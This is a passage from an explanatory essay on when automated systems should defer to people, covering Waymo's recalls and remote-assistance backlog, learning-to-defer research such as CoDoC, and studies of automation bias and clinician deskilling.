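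The report lists 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, but the violations continued. Koopman describes one on 12 January 2026, by which time the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo declined. Koopman doubts the company's explanation, because in many of the videos the cars don't visibly stop or slow down before passing the bus.

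In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). "A majority" of the incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, according to the NHTSA filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March, and the opening of an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the recall failed.

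Koopman compares 24 school-bus violations in Waymo's fleet of 200 Austin cars, or 12%, with violations by roughly 1% of the area's human drivers. That exaggerates the gap, because a taxi on the road all day passes many more school buses than a family car does. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped buses. His comparison of repeat violations is stronger. About 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the error after two attempts to correct it.

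School buses also fit the heavy-tail argument poorly, because they are common and Waymo had encountered them for years. An update made the software worse at something it had apparently handled before. Koopman's arithmetic does not account for such regressions, which can make cases that were automated early, on good evidence, dangerous later.

The flooded-road recall involves a different kind of error, in which the car detects a hazard but responds wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo approached floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the report, and used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. About two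 weeks later, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

### Construction zones and emergency scenes

The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 occasions in the spring of 2026 when Waymos entered freeway construction zones. Six were in the Phoenix area, five of them on one day, and the cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told the New York Times that the car swerved through the cones, accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers while police officers shouted at it to stop.

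Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for a car entering a construction zone. The car may have failed to recognise the zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first is a failure to detect a novel situation. In the second case, the car may have recognised the zone and entered it anyway, so a better test for unfamiliar scenes wouldn't necessarily have kept it out.

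Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, updated the software and began restoring the service in late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways two days later. A spokesman for the state's motor vehicle department told KQED that the repeated entries into closed lanes were an "imminent hazard" and had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and removed freeway trips nationwide. It issued another recall the same day because its cars didn't always stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

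Emergency scenes caused a dispute over what counts as rare. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and paramedics. In passages quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), he complained that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the description of such scenes as edge cases. The letter went to the whole industry, but Axios, in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), considered Waymo its obvious target.

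A driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance can cause severe harm without crashing. If a patient dies because the taxi delayed paramedics by four minutes, the death doesn't appear in Waymo's comparison because there was no crash. Nobody seems to have measured how often such delays happen or how much they harm patients, so the severity of these errors is largely unknown.

Waymo says edge cases are becoming less frequent as it expands, which may be true even though reports of them are increasing. The New York Times counted three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, compared with three in the previous 22 months, so the monthly rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. The fleet has grown more than fivefold since early 2025. But a recall can cover one incident or dozens, so testing Waymo's claim would require the number of incidents per mile.

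Koopman worries that robotaxi companies may not be able to fix problems as fast as they expand. In The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems that scaling creates*, he says they haven't fixed their cars' problems with floods and construction zones, among others.

These failures support that concern better than they support the idea of 100,000 unseen surprises. The company already knew about the problems with school buses, floods and roadworks, and two of the three continued after a software change meant to correct them. The failures could still fit a heavy tail, because "construction zone" may cover thousands of arrangements of cones, lanes, signs and workers, and fixing the ones seen in May may do little for the ones that appear in October. The public reports don't give enough detail to tell whether that happened.

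### Severe errors and harmless outcomes

Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the November construction-zone incidents. Koopman responds to this kind of defence by arguing that an event that could have been severe is still a safety problem, and that companies can't rely on luck as their operations grow.

The 11 closed-lane incidents between October and November all ended harmlessly, which supports him up to a point. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of a collision, there would still have been a 31% chance of no collisions at all. If the risk had been one in four, that chance would have been only 4%. The clean record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it is compatible with a risk that no road authority would accept around people working on foot. The evidence is weaker if several cars entered the same closure on the same night, because those cars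 faced much the same conditions.

The absence of injuries has another possible explanation besides luck. In the school bus recall, Waymo notes that the sensors and software that detect and avoid people kept working while the cars passed the buses. A car that fails to stop for a bus may therefore still brake for a child it detects. This is plausible because Waymo's rate of pedestrian crashes causing injury is 93% below the benchmark. But a child who steps out from in front of a bus may be hidden until the car is very close, which is why the law requires drivers to stop whether or not they can see anyone. And in a flood, avoiding other road users doesn't keep the car from losing control.

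Koopman and Waymo also disagree about what to compare. Waymo compares total harm, and on surface streets its case is strong. The three serious crashes in its record already include any that happened beside a school bus before July 2026, and the bad behaviour around buses would have had to cause about 55 more to cancel the benefit. Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation. Under his standard, a large reduction in crashes at intersections can't offset a new danger to children getting off a bus.

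An operator can often exclude a dangerous situation and keep the rest of its service. Koopman proposed that Waymo treat stopped school buses as outside its operating limits until it could handle them, for example by avoiding bus routes at pickup times. Waymo did something similar with floods and freeways. Unlike a confidence threshold, this approach doesn't depend on the car detecting a problem. But it gives up a good deal of useful service, because a ban on freeway trips removes thousands of safe journeys along with the few that would have met a closed lane. It also works only for hazards the company already knows about. Koopman thinks that identifying enough of the others to make the remaining risk acceptable is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

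## Learning when a person would do better

A plain confidence threshold doesn't account for how well people do on the cases it sends them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The program does badly on melanomas without pigment, so it passes every suspected one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would be better off with the program's doubtful answer.

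The same thing can happen with insurance claims. Suppose the insurer's staff get 3% of the claims in the middle band wrong, but 40% of the last 500, because many of those files lack the evidence needed to settle them. The insurer can review at most 500 claims.

| Claims reviewed | Machine's errors on them | Staff's errors on them | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The last 500 | 240 | 200 | 40 |
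| 500 of the 1,500 in the middle band | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The machine is four times as likely to be wrong about a claim in the last band as about one in the middle band, but staff reviews do slightly more good in the middle band. An insurer that automates 95% of its claims and gives staff the last band would therefore do slightly better to have them review the middle band instead.

### The optimal rule

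The machine should defer a case when its expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of consulting that person:

E[machine's loss | *x*] > E[person's loss | *x*] + cost of consulting

Here *x* is all the information the machine has about the case. The person may know more, or may learn more by phoning the claimant, so the person's expected loss is an average over what that extra information could be. The losses can also reflect how severe different errors are.

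*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, in the simple case where all errors count equally and consulting the person carries no penalty, the machine should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer.

Chow's rule, with its fixed cost of review, is a special case. Madras and colleagues show that the two approaches agree if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, because that constant can be added to the cost of review. When the person's loss varies, the two can disagree completely. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as an error. Chow's rule, applied to the average error rates of 12% and 48%, would defer both bands. But a review prevents only 0.09 errors on average in the middle band and 0.08 in the last. Both are below the 0.1 errors that a review costs, so the insurer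 should automate both bands.

If reviews were slightly cheaper, at 0.085 of an error, only the middle band would be worth reviewing. The machine would decide its 8,000 most confident claims and its 500 least confident ones, and staff would decide the 1,500 in between. No single confidence threshold can produce that division. (These are averages for whole bands. The rule applies to each claim separately, and some claims in the last band would probably still be worth a review.)

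An office that can review only a fixed number of cases can rank them by the machine's expected loss minus the person's and review the highest-ranked first. Raghu and colleagues tried this on their retinal photographs. They trained one network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict where doctors would disagree, which they used as a proxy for human error. Doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, as a plain threshold does, gave better results than full automation or doctors alone. Ranking by the difference between the two predictions did better still, and ranking by the actual difference, which no clinic could know in advance, did much better than either.

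The same rule can apply when a system defers to another machine instead of a person. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast decision models that passed their least confident decisions to a slower model that reasons before answering. One fast model, trained for the task, was more accurate than the slower one. Deferring its least confident decisions worked better than deferring random ones, but deferral never raised accuracy above the fast model's own.

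### Training the rule

The insurer doesn't know either expected loss, so it has to estimate both from past claims. For each claim it needs the file, the right decision and the decision a clerk made. The simplest method is to train one model to decide claims and another to predict whether a clerk will be right, then compare their confidence on each new claim.

Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", which trains together the machine's answers and its deferrals to a person, to lower the total loss. Each training case adds the machine's loss if the machine answers it, or the person's loss if the machine defers.

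Joint training helps when a model is too simple to do everything well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model that can only separate two classes with a straight line, working with an expert who is always right about one of two groups of cases. No straight line fits both groups, so training the model on all the cases produces a line that fits neither well. With joint training, the expert can handle the first group and the line can be fitted to the second.

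In 200 simulated trials of a similar problem, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points when a setting made the model ignore cases the expert got right. With the other settings, it did no better than separate training.

The benefit of joint training also depends on the size of the training set. In a test that sorted small photographs into ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew five of the classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy from 2,000 examples, compared with 62.3% for separate training. With the full training set of 50,000, the advantage averaged about one percentage point across experts of different ability. An insurer with a powerful model and plenty of records might therefore gain little from joint training.

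Neither method ensures that errors fall evenly on different groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system for flagging offensive tweets, with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets 22.6 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The reviewer's gap was 3 points. The gap grew to 44.9 points when the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident, and joint training did not reduce it significantly.

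### Surrogate losses and consistency

The insurer wants to minimise the number of wrong decisions, but it can't train a neural network on that number directly. Training adjusts the network in small steps, following the slope of the loss. A small step usually changes no decisions, so the error count stays flat until a decision flips, then jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count.

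Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives each claim three scores, for "pay", "refuse" and "defer", and converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on one claim is

−log *q*(right answer) − *b* · log *q*(defer)

where *q* is the share given to an option, and *b* is 1 if the clerk decided the claim correctly and 0 if not.

Suppose that 70% of claims with a certain kind of file should be paid, and that clerks decide 80% of all claims with such files correctly. The average loss is lowest when the shares for "pay", "refuse" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the machine defers, as the optimal rule requires. If clerks were right only 60% of the time, "pay" would have the largest share and the machine would pay.

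A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent and that a multiclass extension of the loss used by Madras and colleagues is not. In their test on photographs, a system trained with this extension learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring to the expert offered no apparent benefit.

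This kind of consistency assumes that the model can represent any rule, which no real model can. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) discuss two guarantees that apply to a limited class of models. The first, realizable consistency, guarantees that if some model in the class makes no errors together with its experts, minimising the surrogate will find such a model. Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property. The second bounds how far the true loss can be from the best in the class when training has brought the surrogate close to its minimum, with a correction for the limits of the class. Mao and colleagues give a surrogate for several experts that has ordinary consistency and both guarantees, under mild conditions on the class.

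They also cover the case where the model is already trained and nobody can change it. The existing model counts as one of the experts, and a second stage of training produces only the rule for assigning each case to an expert. An insurer that rents its model from a vendor would have to use this two-stage method, so it could not specialise the model in claims that clerks find difficult.

### Choosing among several people

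With several experts, the machine should compare its own expected loss with that of the best person for the case, plus that person's fee. The obvious way to extend the surrogate loss is to add one "defer" option for each person, but this can make training worse.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. Suppose the insurer has five clerks instead of one, each right on 80% of the claims in the last example. The ideal shares become 14% for "pay", 6% for "refuse" and 16% for each clerk. The order is still correct, so the surrogate remains consistent, but a clerk's lead over "pay" has shrunk from 5.6 points to 2. Claims that many clerks got right also affect training more than claims that few got right, so hiring another clerk with the same skills can make the classifier worse.

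An earlier remedy rewards only the highest-scoring clerk among those who were right, which pushes down the scores of the others who were right. A specialist in boat claims who starts with a slightly lower score than a generalist may then never receive boat claims. Montreuil and colleagues instead use one part of the network to estimate the chance of each answer and separate parts to estimate each expert's chance of being right. In simulations, this kept rare specialists in use. On pictures of clothing, it beat the older surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons. Consistency describes only the result of ideal training, so a consistent loss may still be hard to train with an insurer's data.

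The machine may also have to choose what information to buy for the person. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, show how a plausible surrogate can fail at this. Imagine two clerks and an optional report from an engineer. These are their expected costs, including the fee for the report:

| | Without the report | With the report | Score under the surrogate |
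| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Clerk B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The best choice is clerk A without the report. But a surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing the clerk by a loss for choosing the report gives each clerk a score of 2√(*uv*), where *u* and *v* are the costs of using that clerk with and without the report. The surrogate selects clerk B because clerk A's score includes the cost of an expensive option that nobody would use. More data would not correct this, since the surrogate's minimum is in the wrong place.

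### CoDoC

The best-known applied test of learned deferral is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers mainly at Google published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for diagnostic software that a hospital can't modify, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022).

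For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates whether the software or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score, with a weight that sets the balance between missed disease and false alarms. It then defers to the clinician in the ranges of scores where clinicians do better. It smooths its estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the thresholds. With large sets of past cases, it gave nearly the same results as the simpler threshold search that Leibig and colleagues used on German mammograms, but it did better with small sets.

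The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. These are the results at the settings that favoured specificity:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
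| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When CoDoC deferred to the usual two readers, it did at least as well as they did on both measures and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The paper's summary reports 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

The version with one reader needed only 0.15 readings per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues call it more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 13 of the 414 cancers. In their statistical tests, they counted a drop of up to five points as "non-inferior", which is a generous margin for an error as serious as a missed cancer.

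The researchers also tested five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five programs were better than the radiologists on average, but CoDoC still raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity. It did not improve the two most accurate programs.

To find out why, the researchers let CoDoC cheat. They trained it on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even then it hardly improved on those two programs alone, so no deferral rule based only on their scores could have helped much. An insurer could run the same check cheaply before building a deferral system. If the best rule in hindsight saves almost nothing, a rule learned from past data won't do better. (A rule that also used the contents of the file might, because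 it could recognise the kinds of claim that clerks are good at.)

All of these were simulations on past records. Google DeepMind (2023) described its test as a "hypothetical medical setting". The calculations assume that clinicians would judge the deferred cases as they did in their ordinary work, when they also saw all the easy cases.

Other research on breast screening uses fixed rules for deferral. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a study of 306,839 mammograms, the AI acts as second reader when it agrees with the first human reader, and another person is brought in when it doesn't. This rule doesn't require estimating whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right, but a person still has to read every image. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, reports that using AI to sort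 cases consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection, but that replacing the second reader may only move work to the people who settle disagreements.

### Human answers on automated cases

A deferral rule depends on knowing how well people would do on each kind of case, but automation leaves fewer human decisions to learn from. At 80% coverage, the insurer's staff decide 2,000 claims and leave no record of what they would have done with the other 8,000. Old records help for a while, but clerks leave, policies change and new kinds of claim arrive. To measure a clerk's accuracy, the insurer also needs to learn the right decision on each claim from some other source than that clerk.

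One solution is to predict the missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only about 5,000 photographs, so they trained a model on these to predict when people would be wrong, and used its predictions in place of the missing labels for 50,000 others. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate and passed 48% of the photographs to people. A simpler system that compared separate confidence scores was 95.1% accurate and passed only 21%. The simulated person was 95.2% accurate alone, so the simpler system saved most of the human work but did not improve on human accuracy.

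The amount of data needed depends on how much people and the machine differ. Forty local cases were enough for CoDoC to outperform both the diagnostic AI and the clinicians when the researchers moved it to an American population on which the AI did much worse than before. The insurer has the harder problem of comparing a gain of 8 points in one band with a gain of 9 in another. If clerks' errors are independent of the machine's, a sample of 500 claims from the last band would measure the gain there only to within about 6 points. The insurer could be confident that reviews help in both bands, but not that they help more in the middle one.

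When there are several experts, the insurer doesn't have to ask all of them about every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that asks at most one per case. It picks an expert at random, then compares the deferral rules that still fit the data. The more these rules disagree about that expert on that case, the more likely the method is to ask. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which keeps the estimates unbiased. In the paper's experiments, the method matched the accuracy of asking every expert about every case, with less than 40% of the questions. It assumes that the right answers are already known, so the insurer would ask its clerks fewer questions but would still have to establish those answers.

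A rule that keeps learning while in use can also reinforce its own mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must pay to see an expert's answer. One example is a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its raw answers look poor but would be useful once the system learned to subtract the bias. If the system stops buying them too early, it never gets the data to learn this. The paper's method therefore favours asking an expert whose corrected answers might still be good. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers the related case of a pool of experts that changes over time, as it does in any claims office.

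The insurer could avoid this problem by sending staff a small random sample of the claims it would otherwise automate, such as 80 of the first 8,000, without showing them the machine's answer. These reviews would provide information but prevent few errors, because the machine gets only 1% of those claims wrong. If clerks got 3% wrong, using their decisions would add one or two errors. The insurer should therefore record the clerks' decisions and have its most experienced staff settle the claims on which the clerks and the machine disagree.

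## How people cope with the cases left to them

Estimates of how much deferring cases to people would help, including the CoDoC tests, usually take people's accuracy from records of their ordinary work. But that work changes as automation covers more cases. The remaining cases become harder on average, and staff get less practice on ordinary ones. They may also have to help with many cases at once after a long quiet period.

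### A smaller and harder caseload

Suppose the insurer's clerks get 3% of the first 9,500 claims wrong and 40% of the last 500. Suppose also that each claim takes them 5 minutes in the first band, 15 in the middle and an hour in the last.

| Coverage | Claims left to staff | Staff's error rate | Staff time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10,000 | 4.9% | 1,542 hours |
| 80% | 2,000 | 12.3% | 875 hours |
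| 95% | 500 | 40% | 500 hours |

The clerks' error rate is eight times as high at 95% coverage as with no automation, although they are as accurate as before on each kind of claim. A manager who sees only the error rate might think they have become careless. To find out whether their skill has changed, the insurer would have to give them comparable claims before and after automation.

The staff time needed falls much more slowly than the number of claims left to clerks. At 95% coverage, clerks handle 5% of the claims but still need about a third of the original hours. An insurer that cut its staff by 95% would leave the remaining clerks with more than six times as much work as they had time for.

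*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in chemical plants and other process industries. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought about how to support them. Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. She gave examples but didn't measure how large the effect is.

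### When a richer caseload helps

A smaller caseload can also improve people's work, especially when they are looking for something rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a breast screening study published in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

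Deferral raises prevalence in a similar way, because the machine removes cases that are probably normal. The gain in practice is likely to be smaller than in that experiment. In the Spanish screening study, radiologists read about a third of the examinations, so even if that third included every cancer, only about 2% of the examinations they read showed cancer. Detection rose in that study, but the radiologists also had AI support, so the higher prevalence may not be the reason. Readers who expect more cancers may also raise more false alarms.

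The prevalence effect makes the automated cases harder to check. A clerk who audits claims from the insurer's first band, where one decision in a hundred is wrong, will probably overlook some errors that would be obvious in a pile where half the decisions were wrong.

### Telling people that the machine deferred

A person who receives a deferred case may know that the machine passed it on without answering, and knowing this can affect their decision. Simulations that combine decisions that people and the AI made separately omit this effect.

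*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians. Withholding the AI's prediction on some cases partly undid the harm that inaccurate predictions did to their treatment decisions. But when the clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they made significantly more false negative errors, failing to diagnose or treat something they should have. Perhaps they took the abstention as a weak sign that nothing was wrong. This is a poor trade for a hospital worried about severe errors, since a missed disease is often worse than an unnecessary test.

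*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment, had a more encouraging result. It compared four ways of presenting deferred images, with or without a notice of deferral and with or without the model's uncertain prediction. The notice helped people, but even with the notice, showing the prediction could reduce their accuracy, especially when the prediction was wrong. The paper warns that these results probably won't hold across other datasets, uses and levels of expertise, and the clinicians' false negatives support that warning.

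Hiding the doubtful answer seems sensible in both cases. The insurer's machine is wrong on 48% of its last 500 claims, so a clerk who sees its answer first gets advice little better than a coin toss. It is less clear whether clerks should be told that the machine deferred. The insurer could find out by testing both versions on claims whose right answers it knows.

### Loss of practice

Bainbridge expected skills to fade once automation took over ordinary work. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. She also suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

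In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that supports part of this. It combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). For each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then measured how well the rankings matched, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical. Performance tended to be better with more automation while the machine worked (0.51). In the nine experiments that also had people take over after a breakdown, their performance tended to be worse with more automation (−0.34). This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

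The trade-off was sharper when automation chose what to do rather than only analysing information, which suggests that people stay readier to take over if they still make the decisions. But most participants were students doing simulated tasks, and the experiments measured the effects of having just lost track of a situation more than those of losing a skill over years.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same prediction with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not properly test the effect, so it remains uncertain how far results from students apply to experts.

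### Colonoscopists after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

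| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But doctors using AI also found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. A loss of skill or a change in the patients might explain both declines. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

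Lack of practice is a weak explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying growths, per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but the study was too small to rule out that they had begun to miss more of them.

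A larger study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
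| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their rate after AI was about the same as before it, after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their group's result is less certain. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about five points. That is smaller than the Polish estimate, though the two studies counted different things.

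*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. Together, the colonoscopy studies are weak evidence that a few months of AI help harms experienced doctors. Neither study tested what Bainbridge feared most, a generation that never learned the ordinary work. Even the beginners in the Norwegian study had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before it started.

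Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. A simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. An insurer can provide practice more cheaply than a chemical plant, because the random sample of ordinary claims it needs to measure its clerks' accuracy also keeps them familiar with such claims.

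### How a backlog grows

An insurer can usually let a difficult claim wait until Monday, but a stopped driverless taxi blocks the street until someone answers its request for help. If 70 remote helpers each take 30 seconds per request, they can clear 140 requests a minute. They keep up when 100 requests arrive each minute, but at 200 the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

After ten minutes at the higher rate, 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits more than four minutes. If the rate then drops back to 100, the helpers reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and clear it in another 15 minutes. A ten-minute surge therefore causes 25 minutes of delays. After a one-hour surge, a new request would wait 26 minutes, and clearing the backlog would take an hour and a half.

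This does not show in the average rate, because a day with one ten-minute surge averages 101 requests a minute, well within the helpers' capacity. If cars sent their requests independently, at an average of 100 a minute, more than 140 would arrive in the same minute only about once every eleven days, and the helpers would clear the excess almost immediately. Long backlogs come from a shared cause, such as a flood, a faulty software update or a power cut, that makes many cars uncertain about the same thing at once.

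### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections. Tyler Cervini, who was trying to get to the airport, found five of the taxis crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

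Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. During a Saturday power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. City officials were asking residents to stay home, and Waymo had its cars pull over so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

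The confirmation checks were a precaution from Waymo's early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each check was reasonable by itself, since a car that is slightly unsure about a dark intersection should ask for confirmation when the answer will come in seconds. But if the car has to wait several minutes, stopping may create more danger than it avoids, because the car can block an ambulance or force other drivers around it.

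The total work may not have been large. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 helpers could have handled them all in 50 minutes. This estimate is rough because the 30 seconds is invented, some helpers would have been busy with other cities, and the 7,000 excludes cars that failed to cross. Still, it suggests that the timing of the requests and how Waymo handled them mattered more than their number over the day.

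*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have contributed to the delays. Smith has seen companies with such systems. When requests exceed the number their helpers can answer, delays can spiral beyond what the shortage of helpers alone would cause. Robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so helpers might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith was speculating, and he also suggested that the outage might have cut communications or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account confirms the backlog but doesn't mention either of the other two possibilities.

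Koopman told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would happen if thousands of robotaxis stopped after an earthquake. Shane Gusman of Teamsters California, a union group that opposes the expansion of driverless vehicles, called the disruption a clear warning that the technology was premature. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence against that general claim, but it provides little evidence about blocked streets.

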